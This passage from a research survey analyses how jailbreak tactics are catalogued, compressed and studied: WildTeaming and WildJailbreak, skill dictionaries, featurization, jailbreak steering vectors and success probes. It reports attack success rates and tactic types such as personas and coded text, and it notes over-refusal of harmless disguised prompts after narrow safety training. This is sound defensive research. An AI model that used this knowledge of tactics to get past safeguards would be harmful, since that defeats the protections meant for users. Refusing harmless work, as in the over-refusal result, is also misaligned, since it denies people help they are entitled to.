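That ratio is also unfair to large collections. The first prompts in a collection mostly add new tactics, while later ones increasingly repeat them, so the ratio falls as the collection grows. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 0.32 clusters per prompt on its own, but adding it to WildChat raises the total by only 1,785 clusters, or 0.23 per added prompt. DecodingTrust, a benchmark left out of the table because it supplied only five prompts, has five clusters and therefore the maximum ratio of 1.0.

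Raw counts therefore favor the larger sample, while the ratio favors the smaller one. If the larger sample is ahead on both, its size can't be the reason. The logs are ahead on both measures when compared with TrustLLM, PAP and the safety-training data, which supports the claim for those three. Compared with PAIR, TAP and DAN, the logs are ahead on only one of the two measures.

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare species counts at two sites after catching more animals at one. They correct for it with rarefaction, which shrinks the larger sample. Here a researcher would draw 400 chat-log prompts at random, count their clusters, repeat this many times and compare the average with PAIR's 162. Mentions per prompt need no such correction, because an average doesn't systematically rise or fall with sample size. The chat logs average considerably more mentions per prompt than PAIR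 but slightly fewer than DAN.

A separate experiment did give two methods equal effort. WildTeaming has a second stage, in which a language model rewrites harmful requests using tactics sampled from the mined pool. Jiang and colleagues gave this stage and PAIR 30 tries at each request and counted how many different attacks succeeded. Their score is

$$\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$$

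where $\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$ is the share of requests for which a method found $i$ distinct successful attacks within 30 tries. Against the small model Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%. Against GPT-4 the scores were 60.1% and 44.9%. The gap is real, but WildTeaming draws different tactics for each attempt, which builds variety into the method. Sampling from a hand-built catalogue might have produced some of the same advantage.

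### The WildJailbreak dataset

Jiang and colleagues used the rewriting stage to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses for safety training. It has four parts. GPT-4 wrote the first two, which are 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 plain harmless ones that resemble them, for instance by sharing an alarming word. The other two parts are disguised versions, of which 82,728 are harmful and 78,706 are harmless. Two language models produced the disguised harmful prompts by applying between two and seven mined tactics to each plain request. The harmful prompts come with refusals and the harmless ones with helpful answers.

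The disguised harmless prompts are meant to stop a model from treating the disguise itself as dangerous. A model trained on role-play only in harmful prompts could learn to refuse all role-play.

To test the dataset, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with refusals removed, plus up to 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better. The plain requests come from the HarmBench benchmark. The last two columns use new prompts that the researchers made the same way as WildJailbreak.

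| Training data | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak test | Refusals, disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data without refusals | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Original general data | 20.8 | 49.7 | 60.4 | 1.6 |
| Plus all four parts | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plus plain prompts only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus disguised prompts only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
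| Plus harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |

Training on plain prompts made the model refuse plain requests, but it still gave harmful answers to 57.5% of disguised ones. This is roughly what Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization predicts, since the safety training never covered disguised prompts. Training only on harmful prompts made the model refuse nearly every disguised harmful prompt, but it also refused more than half of the disguised harmless ones, so it had apparently learned to react to the disguise.

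The WildJailbreak test, where harmful answers dropped to 1.7%, uses prompts from the same tactic pool and much the same rewriting process as the training data. DAN is a better test because other people wrote its prompts. Training on the full dataset reduced harmful answers there to 14.0%. A model that the researchers trained on older public safety data still gave harmful answers to 27.3%, even though that data included DAN prompts. But DAN relies heavily on personas, which the mined tactics cover well, so this isn't strong evidence about unfamiliar tactics.

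These 2024 results come from a small model that was already a year old, so a developer shouldn't expect the same percentages from current systems. The main training experiments varied the kind and amount of data but not the number of tactics, so training on rewrites that used only the 35 seeds might have worked just as well.

### Compressing published attacks into a dictionary

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill is roughly what other researchers call a tactic. If so, defenders could prepare for future attacks by training on combinations that cover the old skills.

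For *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, researchers extracted 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline compared each original request with its jailbreak version to pick out the skills, and language models wrote the descriptions. The researchers then split the attacks at 15 August 2024, compressed the skills from the earlier attacks into about 397 primitives, and tried to express the skills from the later attacks in terms of those primitives. The paper reports a compression of about 35 to 1, which would fit if about 13,900 of the 16,901 skills came from before the cutoff.

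The compression uses sparse dictionary learning, which represents each item as a weighted sum of a few elements from a learned set. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) gives a standard objective for methods of this kind:

$$\min_{\mathbf{d},\,w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\mathbf{x}_i-\sum_{k}w_{ik}\,\mathbf{d}_k\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_{k}|w_{ik}|\Big]$$

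For tactics, $\mathbf{x}_i$ would be the embedding of one skill description. Each $\mathbf{d}_k$ is a primitive, and the weight $w_{ik}$ is how much of it goes into description $i$. The two terms serve the same purposes as in a sparse autoencoder's objective, but the algorithm reconstructs descriptions of prompts instead of a model's activations. The primitives have a maximum length because otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty just by making them longer and the weights smaller. The algorithm alternates between finding the best weights for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for those weights.

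Clustering puts each description in a single group, and this causes trouble when a description mentions two tactics. Consider three descriptions of prompts to the cinema chatbot, with embeddings of only two numbers:

- "Gives the chatbot a character to play": $\mathbf{x}_1=(1,0)$
- "Writes the question in code": $\mathbf{x}_2=(0,1)$
- "Has the character speak in code": $\mathbf{x}_3=(0.71,0.71)$

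The third description has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each of the others. This is below WildTeaming's threshold of 0.75, so clustering at that threshold would put it in its own cluster, as though it were a new tactic. If the researcher allowed only two clusters, it would have to join one of them, and the clustering would not capture the other half of its meaning.

A dictionary whose two primitives are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can describe all three. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best weights for the third description are about 0.61 on each primitive, slightly below 0.71 because of the penalty, and the total objective is 0.13. Using only one primitive would lower the penalty but leave half the description unexplained, raising the objective to 0.32.

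The gap between the number of clusters and the number of primitives grows with the number of tactics. Ten tactics can form 45 different pairs, so if many descriptions mention two at once, clustering could produce dozens of groups where a dictionary needs ten primitives. This is one reason not to read 5,688 clusters and 397 primitives as competing estimates of how many tactics exist. The two totals also come from different sources and depend on settings that the researchers choose. WildTeaming also asks GPT-4 to list tactics separately, which should keep most combinations out of its definitions, but one of its sample definitions both gives the model a detailed persona and sets out that persona's relationships with other characters.

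### Recombined attacks or recycled vocabulary?

The dictionary needed only about five to seven primitives on average to reconstruct a skill from after the cutoff. The researchers also scored how well the primitives explained these skills. The score rose as the dictionary covered more earlier attacks, then levelled off at around 4.3 to 4.4. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* presents this plateau as the core evidence that new attacks are becoming less novel.

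This argument is weak because the dictionary reconstructs descriptions of attacks, not the attacks themselves. A visitor might invent a crossword whose answers spell out how the film ends, a trick unlike any tried before. A language model might describe it as "uses an indirect format to obscure a restricted request". Earlier descriptions will almost certainly have mentioned indirect formats and obscured requests, so the dictionary will reconstruct this description easily. But the earlier attacks used to train a filter might include nothing resembling a crossword.

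Any new jailbreak trick can be called a recombination of old ones if the tricks are described generally enough. If every prompt that "hides what it is asking for" counts as using the same trick, people invented almost nothing after 2022. Testing the hypothesis that new jailbreaks recombine old tricks therefore requires descriptions specific enough to distinguish a new trick from the old ones. Reconstructing new jailbreaks well from the old descriptions isn't enough to show that the descriptions are that specific.

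The rising score is consistent with both explanations. If later attacks reuse old skills, a bigger collection of those skills should explain them better. But if a language model keeps describing attacks in the same stock phrases, a bigger collection will also cover more of the phrases. In both cases the score should level off once the collection has captured most of what recurs. An average can also stay high while a few descriptions fit badly, and those few could be the new tactics that defenders most need to know about.

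Some fairly easy checks would help. Researchers could have a different model, with different instructions, describe the later attacks. If the fit drops sharply, much of it came from shared phrasing. They could also test how well the dictionary reconstructs descriptions of something unrelated, such as sales techniques. Finally, they could build the dictionary from the later attacks and test it on the earlier ones. An equally good fit would suggest that the descriptions are alike in both periods, which is compatible with reuse but isn't evidence that later attackers built on earlier work.

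The choice of attacks also matters, because academic papers build on each other and their attacks may overlap more than attacks from people who don't read them. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* notes that two published methods, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, both use an academic pretext. The expert collection dominated by ciphers, described in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), would be a harder test, because most of its jailbreaks came from people attacking deployed safeguards. The time split also tests the dictionary on only about three months of later research, since the last papers date from November 2024.

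Training gives better evidence, because a model's refusals don't depend on how anyone describes the attack. Dabas and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B on prompts that combine several primitives, a method they call ASCoT. They report that this made the models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, without causing much over-refusal. One of the trained models resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini did, at a similar rate of over-refusal.

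Training on old skills seems to help against later attacks, but the reasons may have little to do with recombination. Varied and difficult training prompts may make a model more alert to harmful intent in general, and WildJailbreak improved results on DAN without any dictionary. Dabas and colleagues argue against this explanation with experiments in which broader coverage of skills mattered and more data alone was not enough. A more direct test would leave particular primitives out of training. If the recombination hypothesis is right, the model should then do worst against the later attacks that use the missing primitives.

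### Whether the target model sees the same differences

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) question both projects' assumption that prompts with different tactic descriptions teach a model different things. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers covering the same two years and recorded the activations of Mistral-7B, a weakly safety-trained model, at the last token of each prompt. When they plotted these activations in two dimensions, attacks from different papers overlapped heavily even though their texts looked different. But a two-dimensional plot can make separate groups appear to overlap, and the researchers needed 25 dimensions to retain 73% of the variation.

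They then used those 25 dimensions to choose training examples, repeatedly picking the prompt farthest from those already chosen so that a small training set would cover as much of the space as possible. With 100 jailbreak prompts in the training set, the model refused 498 of 2,000 WildJailbreak test prompts, compared with 461 when they chose the training prompts at random. On another 2,000 prompts that combined skills from the earlier dictionary work, it refused 940, compared with 905 for random selection.

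The method beat random selection, the only alternative the researchers tested, at every training size they tried, from 50 prompts to 100, but always by less than two percentage points. To find out whether activations are a better guide than tactic labels, they would need to compare the method with a training set chosen to cover as many labelled tactics as possible.

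## Twenty discovered features tested against 500 tactic clusters

Many of WildTeaming's thousands of tactic clusters describe nearly the same trick, so a much shorter list might work just as well. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues tested this in *Dataset Featurization* (2025). Their algorithm picked 20 text features from a sample of jailbreak prompts, and they compared attacks based on these features with attacks based on 500 of WildTeaming's clusters. The two kinds of attack succeeded about equally often. This is decent evidence that generating working jailbreaks doesn't require a long catalogue, but much weaker evidence that the 20 features capture what makes jailbreaks work.

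### Choosing features that make a text easier to predict

The algorithm treats a feature as good if it helps a language model predict the text. For example, if a prompt is a story about an usher, giving the model that description makes the prompt's words easier to predict, which lowers the model's perplexity on the prompt.

GPT-4o generates candidate features by comparing each of 1,000 sampled prompts with five others drawn at random. For each prompt, it proposes five features that set it apart, each in ten words or fewer, for a total of 5,000 candidates. The comparison makes GPT-4o less likely to propose features shared by the whole sample, such as containing a request.

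Many candidates are rewordings of one another, so the algorithm embeds them, sorts the embeddings into as many groups as there are prompts, and keeps one random candidate from each group. GPT-4o then judges whether each remaining feature is true of each prompt, and must answer yes or no even in unclear cases. The algorithm drops any feature that is true of fewer than 5% of the prompts.

A smaller language model then helps to make the final selection. It reads the features that are true of a text and computes the perplexity of the text itself. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ texts, Bravansky and colleagues take the mean:

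$$\text{PPL}(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{PPL}\big(x^{(n)}\mid\phi(x^{(n)})\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the set of chosen features, and $\phi(x^{(n)})$ lists the ones that are true of text $x^{(n)}$. The algorithm starts with an empty set, tries every candidate, adds the one that gives the lowest mean, and repeats with the remaining candidates. It stops when it has as many features as the researchers asked for, or when no candidate lowers the mean. (The published pseudocode has its inequality signs reversed, so copying it literally would select the features that raise perplexity most.) This greedy method adds one feature at a time, which saves a lot of computation but can miss two features that help only in combination.

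Averaging the perplexity of each text stops long texts from dominating the mean, but texts that are hard to predict still count for more. If one text's perplexity falls from 60 to 45 and another's from 20 to 15, both have fallen by a quarter, but the first contributes three times as much to the change in the mean.

For jailbreak prompts, the smaller model also receives the plain request before it scores the disguised version. The plain request already supplies the topic, so a feature should get most of its credit for describing the disguise.

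### An example with four prompts

Suppose the sample contains four prompts to the cinema chatbot, each with a perplexity of 20. Three tell a story, and the fourth is in Morse code. Telling the model that a prompt contains a story improves its predictions of the text a little, but telling it that a prompt is in Morse code improves them a lot, because it then assigns much less probability to English words.

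| Features the model is given | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Morse code | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Tells a story" | 16 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 17 |
| "Is in Morse code" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 16.5 |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 13.5 |

The algorithm chooses the Morse code feature first, even though it applies to only one prompt, because 16.5 is lower than 17. So the criterion doesn't simply favor the most common feature. The algorithm adds the story feature next, which lowers the mean to 13.5. Another candidate, such as "has a fictional setting", would probably add little, because the story feature already leads the model to predict fiction in the same three prompts.

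The 5% rule limits this tolerance for rare features. If 40 prompts in a sample of 1,000 were in Morse code, the algorithm would discard that feature before computing any perplexities, no matter how much the feature would have helped.

### A check on texts with known categories

Bravansky and colleagues first tried the algorithm on encyclopedia entries, *New York Times* articles and Amazon reviews that already had category labels. They ran it without the labels on five categories at a time, with 100 texts in each. They then trained a simple classifier to recover each text's category from its features alone. For comparison, they showed GPT-4o 100 of the texts and asked it for topic-related features.

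With 20 features from the algorithm, the classifier got 85.1% of the newspaper articles right, compared with 62.7% for the features that GPT-4o proposed directly. Guessing would give 20%. The figures for the Amazon reviews were 73.5% and 62.9%, and both methods reached at least 98% on the encyclopedia entries. When the researchers replaced the algorithm's final selection step with a random draw from the merged list, accuracy fell to 74.9% on the articles and 58.1% on the reviews. The direct request to GPT-4o was at a disadvantage, though, because GPT-4o saw only a fifth of the texts.

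The features rarely matched the categories in meaning. Another language model checked each category label for a feature with the same meaning. For the newspaper articles, it found a match for fewer than one category in five on average. A set of features can therefore separate categories well without naming them. If the same holds for jailbreaks, a feature could pick out the prompts that use a tactic without describing the tactic.

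### Twenty features from 1,000 jailbreak prompts

For the jailbreak study, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. The tactics in these prompts come from WildTeaming's top 500 clusters, which contain about 85,000 of the 105,000 mined mentions. The researchers computed perplexities with Mistral 7B because Llama 3.1 8B, their usual choice, sometimes refused. The algorithm extracted 50 features, and the main comparison uses the top 20.

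Several of the 20 features, such as a role-play, a research task or a threat meant to make the model comply, would fit in any hand-built catalogue. Others describe style, such as an inviting introduction or a monologue format. About a third involve stories or role-play, so the list contains fewer than 20 separate tactics.

One of the 20 features is that the prompt *lacks* coded language. This is because the algorithm shows the smaller model only the features that are true of a text, so it can convey an absence only by making that absence a feature. Knowing that a prompt contains no coded language probably helps a model predict it. But this absence is hard to call a tactic, and the attacking model still received it as a strategy to apply in the comparison.

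### How the comparison worked

The researchers took 159 plain harmful requests from HarmBench and had Mistral 7B write 30 disguised versions of each request with each method. For the WildTeaming method, Mistral received four tactics, each from a different cluster, with definitions and sometimes examples. For the other method, it received four of the 20 features, each described in a single sentence. The researchers tested the disguised requests on three models from 2024 and used HarmBench's classifier to decide which answers were harmful.

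Neither condition used the filters that WildTeaming normally applies to remove off-topic and low-risk attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that adding these filters raised the score for distinct attacks on Vicuna-7B from 83.4 to 86.8. The clusters were therefore tested in a slightly weaker setup than WildTeaming's usual one, although the features might also have gained from filtering.

Bravansky and colleagues borrowed their measures from WildTeaming. A request counts as a success if at least one of its 30 versions works. The score for distinct attacks is the same average on which WildTeaming beat PAIR, taken over one to five different successful attacks. Two attacks count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. The last two columns give the average similarity among successful attacks, so lower values mean more variety.

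| Target | Source of tactics | Success (%) | Tries to first success | Distinct attacks (%) | Similarity, first five | Similarity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 500 clusters | 81.8 | 6.02 | 71.2 | 0.702 | 0.542 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20 features | 83.6 | 9.24 | 60.6 | 0.705 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4o | 500 clusters | 69.2 | 10.08 | 45.9 | 0.710 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o | 20 features | 71.1 | 9.19 | 49.4 | 0.709 | 0.530 |
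| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 clusters | 44.7 | 11.72 | 18.2 | 0.740 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 features | 44.7 | 11.96 | 20.9 | 0.724 | 0.514 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 features, from prompts it did not refuse | 47.8 | 9.53 | 23.3 | 0.740 | 0.524 |

The original 20 features match or slightly beat the clusters on success against all three models, with a list 25 times shorter. The lead of 83.6% to 81.8% is only 133 of 159 requests against 130, and the lead on GPT-4o is also three requests. The margin of error on these differences is roughly 8 to 11 percentage points, or somewhat less because both methods attacked the same requests. The results therefore don't rule out a moderate advantage for either method.

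The clearest difference is on Gemini, where the score for distinct attacks fell from 71.2 with the clusters to 60.6 with the features. The features did slightly better at finding at least one distinct attack, which is the same as succeeding at all, so the whole drop must come from lower rates of finding two or more. Averaged over two to five attacks, the features scored about 55% and the clusters about 69%.

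Bravansky and colleagues suggest that Gemini responds well to infrequent attack patterns, which the 5% rule removes. This is plausible, and they could test it by lowering the threshold. But the features also needed about 50% more tries than the tactic clusters to get their first success on Gemini. If each try was less likely to work, the method would find fewer distinct attacks even if its attacks were just as varied. The two methods' similarity scores on Gemini are almost identical, which fits this second explanation better.

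### Why a short list could keep up

Success within 30 tries is fairly easy to achieve. When Bravansky and colleagues varied the number of features from 5 to 50, five were enough for a high success rate. Adding more mainly made the attacks more varied, and the gains levelled off at around 20. If five broad features do nearly as well as 20, then a tie between 20 features and 500 clusters is weak evidence that the 20 summarize the 500.

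Mistral itself may have contributed to the attacks' success. In both conditions, its instructions allowed it to add strategies that were not on its list, and they included the same worked example, which combined five tactics. An attack nominally based on four features might therefore have worked because of something else Mistral added. The study did not test Mistral with 20 randomly chosen clusters or with no tactics at all, and both conditions would help to settle this. If 20 random clusters did just as well, the algorithm's selection would matter little for success.

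The 25-fold compression is also partly a result of the design. Each WildJailbreak prompt uses two to seven of the 500 clusters, or about 4.5 on average if every number is equally likely. If the sampling was even, each cluster would appear in about $4.5/500 = 0.9\%$ of the prompts, so a feature that matched only one cluster would fall well short of the 5% threshold. To meet the threshold, a feature would have to cover the equivalent of five or six clusters, or describe something that the writing models did regardless of their instructions. The method would therefore have produced broad features even if narrower ones described the prompts better.

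This matters more for a tactic that is rare and unlike the others than for near-synonymous clusters, which can be merged without losing anything. A filter designer who replaced the 500 clusters with the 20 features would have no entry for such a tactic.

The measures of variety don't show how much was lost. Two random sets of four features from a list of 20 share at least one feature 62% of the time. For sets drawn from 500 clusters, the figure is about 3%. Yet the successful attacks from one method are about as similar to one another as those from the other. The 500 clusters may overlap so much in meaning that they amount to a few dozen tactics. Or sentence embeddings may mostly reflect other things, such as the topic of the request, and barely reflect which tactics a prompt uses. Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may miss finer differences in variety, and suggest this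 as a reason for the levelling-off at 20 features.

One of WildTeaming's measures addresses the question more directly by counting the distinct tactic clusters in successful attacks. In the original tests, WildTeaming's attacks contained 39 to 61 clusters, depending on the target, while PAIR's contained 26 to 30. Bravansky and colleagues adopted most of WildTeaming's measures but don't report this one. If the attacks based on 20 features contained about as many clusters as those based on the 500 tactic clusters, the case for the short list would be much stronger.

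### Describing prompts and explaining success

The algorithm chooses features that make prompts easier to predict, without considering how target models answer them. A feature such as "written in the first person" could lower perplexity on hundreds of prompts without making a model more likely to comply with them. Even among genuine tactics, the more common ones are not always more effective, as Giarrusso and colleagues found in the Rome challenge.

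Someone who worked on *Dataset Featurization* later described the approach, in a comment on a blog post, as "kind of a natural language PCA". Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a dataset varies most and discards the rest, including any that matter for the question at hand. The featurization approach may likewise miss a rare tactic that accounts for little of the variation among jailbreak prompts, even if that tactic is the one that gets past a particular model.

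The researchers also tried a version that takes the model's behaviour into account. They ran 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak through Llama 3.1 8B and kept the 536 that it didn't refuse, according to the classifier WildGuard. The algorithm then extracted 20 new features from these prompts alone. The new features have more to do with safety norms and positive language than the original 50, which mostly concern narratives, scenarios and the structure of the prompt. Attacks based on the new features succeeded on 76 requests against Llama, five more than attacks based on the original ones, and needed fewer tries.

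Five requests out of 159 is within the range of chance, and the table reports this version only for Llama, the model that had supplied the filter. The new list also may not explain why the prompts worked, because the algorithm was never given the 4,464 prompts that Llama refused. If positive language is just as common in those, it is a general trait of WildJailbreak's prompts and doesn't explain why some of them worked. The researchers could easily check this by having GPT-4o mark the same 20 features on a sample of refused prompts and comparing the frequencies.

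Language models wrote the prompts, and *WildTeaming at Scale* warns that these prompts don't fully resemble what users write and may carry the style of the models that produced them. Some of the features may therefore describe how Mixtral and GPT-4 write when asked for a jailbreak. Running the algorithm on the original chat-log prompts would avoid this. It would also remove the circularity of comparing 500 clusters with features extracted from prompts built from those clusters.

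Even if the two lists succeeded equally often, they might exploit different weaknesses. Suppose one visitor to the cinema chatbot uses a handbook of 500 tricks and another uses a card with 20, and each learns the endings of seven films out of ten. They may have learned different endings, or learned the same endings by exploiting different weaknesses. On GPT-4o, the features succeeded on 113 requests and the clusters on 110. Anywhere from 64 to 110 requests could be in both groups, and the published totals don't show how many are. If the overlap were small, each list would contain something that the other lacks.

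### Text features are not internal features

The 20 features are all text features. The researchers used Mistral 7B's perplexity to help select them, but didn't examine activations in Mistral or in any of the target models. Their result therefore can't show that the target models represent these features, let alone that the features cause the models to comply.

The blog post *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* describes another method that uses only the text. A language model names 20 to 30 features for each stretch of conversation, and the researchers cluster similar ones. According to the post, these features, unlike SAE latents, aren't directly related to what the target model computed, so researchers can't use them for steering.

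The same project trained simple classifiers on 100,000 chat transcripts to predict the features of a reply from those of the user's message. This mostly failed, and the successes were largely obvious, such as predicting Korean text in the reply from Korean in the message. The project was exploratory and didn't focus on jailbreaks, and its measure is demanding for rare features. Still, even a good description of a prompt's text may leave out much of what determines the response.

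No published study appears to have compared a small set of SAE latents with a tactic catalogue in the same way. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares latents with features that language models propose, but on general data-analysis tasks. The closest test is in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which compares scenarios derived from SAE latents with scenarios that a language model wrote unaided.

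A fair comparison would be awkward because Mistral needs instructions in words and can't follow a direction in another model's activations, so someone would first have to describe each latent in words. If attacks based on those descriptions then did worse than attacks based on the catalogue, the problem might be the latents or the wording. A researcher could tell which by checking whether the attacks activate the intended latents.

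## Shared directions and probes inside the model

Researchers who can read a model's activations can compare jailbreaks without describing the tactics in words. Two studies that did this got results that seem to conflict, but they can both be right because the studies compared different groups of prompts. Ball and colleagues found that different types of jailbreak shift a model's activations in similar directions, and that undoing the shift from one type usually stops the other types of jailbreak too. Kirch and colleagues found that probes trained on some attack methods often fail on a new one, and concluded that different methods exploit different features.

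### How to compute a jailbreak vector

Ball and colleagues started with 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, mostly from Wei and colleagues' collection. For each type they measured the change in activations at the last token of the instruction. The average change over 282 requests is the jailbreak vector for type $j$:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\big(\mathbf{a}_j(p)-\mathbf{a}_0(p)\big)$$

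Here $D$ is the set of requests, $\mathbf{a}_j(p)$ is the activation for request $p$ with the jailbreak, and $\mathbf{a}_0(p)$ is the activation without it. Subtracting and averaging mostly remove each request's topic and keep what the jailbreak adds to nearly all requests.

The main analysis covers four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, with 12 to 14 effective jailbreak types for each. In every model, every pair of vectors had positive cosine similarity. Most of the values were between 0.4 and 0.6 in an earlier version of the paper, and the means were between 0.49 and 0.66 in the version published in 2026. By comparison, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to 0.

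Activations can cluster in a narrow cone, though, which would make even unrelated vectors look similar. To check for this, Ball and colleagues also compared the jailbreak vectors with a vector for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian, which doesn't jailbreak these models. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those were to one another.

### What a cosine of 0.5 means

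Suppose that each jailbreak vector has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part $\mathbf{s}$ and a remainder $\mathbf{u}_j$ of its own. Suppose also that the remainders are at right angles to $\mathbf{s}$ and to one another. For two different types $i$ and $j$,

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j) = (\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{u}_i)\cdot(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{u}_j) = \|\mathbf{s}\|^2$$

because every other product is zero. If the cosine is 0.5, then $\|\mathbf{s}\|^2 = 0.5$. The squared length of each vector is $\|\mathbf{s}\|^2+\|\mathbf{u}_j\|^2 = 1$, so half of it is shared and half belongs to that jailbreak type alone.

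Real remainders won't be exactly at right angles, since two jailbreaks that both use fiction probably have something extra in common. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. The average $\mathbf{m}$ of 13 vectors of length 1 whose pairwise cosines average 0.5 has squared length

$$\|\mathbf{m}\|^2 = \frac{13 + 13\cdot 12\cdot 0.5}{13^2} \approx 0.54$$

On average, at least 54% of each vector's squared length must lie along the direction of $\mathbf{m}$, whatever the remainders look like.

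The earlier version of the paper also plots the individual activation differences using PCA, and they form clear clusters by jailbreak type. Even the GCG suffixes form a cluster, although each one is different. Because PCA subtracts the average before measuring variation, the plot doesn't show any shift that all the jailbreaks share.

### Stopping one attack with another attack's vector

Similar vectors may not have similar effects, so Ball and colleagues also used the vectors to steer the models. They took 20 successful prompts of each type, so the success rate without steering was 100%. They then subtracted each jailbreak vector in turn while the model ran and, for comparison, a random vector of the same length. The table gives the average success rate after steering.

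| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The vectors, including the one from GCG suffixes, worked across jailbreak types and across the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed. Random vectors also lowered the success rate, but far less, and partly because they garbled the answers. Results were similar for three Llama models with stronger safety training, based on at most 50 successful jailbreaks per model.

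However, a vector that made a model refuse everything would also pass this test. Steering worked best on Qwen, but it also cut that model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 16 percentage points. The Vicuna and MPT models lost at most 2.8 points, so their results are more convincing. A more direct check would be to steer the model on harmless requests disguised in the same ways, like those in WildJailbreak, and see whether it still answers them.

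Ball and colleagues suspected that different jailbreaks all weaken the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. They had ChatGPT turn each harmful request into a harmless one with nearly the same wording, and used the average difference in activations as a harmfulness vector. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed clearly away from it. Successful jailbreaks also made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to the harmfulness vector. The jailbreak types that reduced this similarity most were not the ones that succeeded most often, but this isn't strong evidence against the idea because the researchers measured only successful prompts.

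For the third column of the table, Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector before steering, and in three of the four models far more attacks succeeded again. That direction therefore accounts for much of the steering effect. Yet removing it hardly changed the cosine similarities between the jailbreak vectors. At least in the Vicuna models, most of what makes the vectors similar seems to differ from what helps them restore refusal.

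### Prompt length and template wording

A plain request is usually one sentence. Most jailbreak versions are longer, give instructions about how to answer, and place the request inside a frame. Subtracting the model's activations for one from its activations for the other therefore also captures differences in length and instructions, whether or not they affect refusal.

A visitor might ask the cinema chatbot which snacks are on sale, first in one line and then in a long letter that specifies the format of the reply. The difference between the model's activations on the two prompts could closely resemble a jailbreak vector, even though the chatbot would have answered both.

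The Italian control can't rule out that the other vectors are similar because their prompts share length and template wording. A translated request is about as long as the original and has no template around it, so its vector should differ from the others under that explanation too. The happiness vector has the same problem.

Among the studies discussed here, only Arditi and colleagues control directly for length. They ran a small Qwen model on 128 harmful requests, each in three versions: plain, with an optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how strongly the activations pointed in a direction associated with refusal. The random suffixes left this signal high, while the optimized suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. Extra length therefore doesn't explain the weaker refusal signal. But they tested only one model and one optimized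 suffix, and a random string doesn't control for the instructions and framing in a template. The experiment also didn't test whether different attack types are similar.

Researchers could fairly easily run a control for the jailbreak vectors by wrapping the harmful requests in long templates that don't jailbreak the model, computing vectors in the usual way and comparing them with the existing ones. If the cosines were again around 0.5, length and wording could account for most of the similarity.

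### Predicting which attempts succeed

Kirch and colleagues compared successful and failed jailbreak attempts. They report 10,800 attempts on five open models, though 35 methods applied to 300 requests would make 10,500. The other 300 may be the requests with no jailbreak applied.

Besides the linear probe, they trained a small transformer and a neural network with eight hidden units (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). Both can detect more complicated patterns than the linear probe can, such as a direction that matters only when another is present. In the main experiments, all three probes used activations averaged over the model's layers.

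When every attack method appeared in the training data, the probes predicted success with over 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then held out the ten most successful methods one at a time. The last three columns show average accuracy in this test.

| Model | Success rate of best method | Linear | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
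| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | over 90% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | over 60% | 41% | 48% | 51% |

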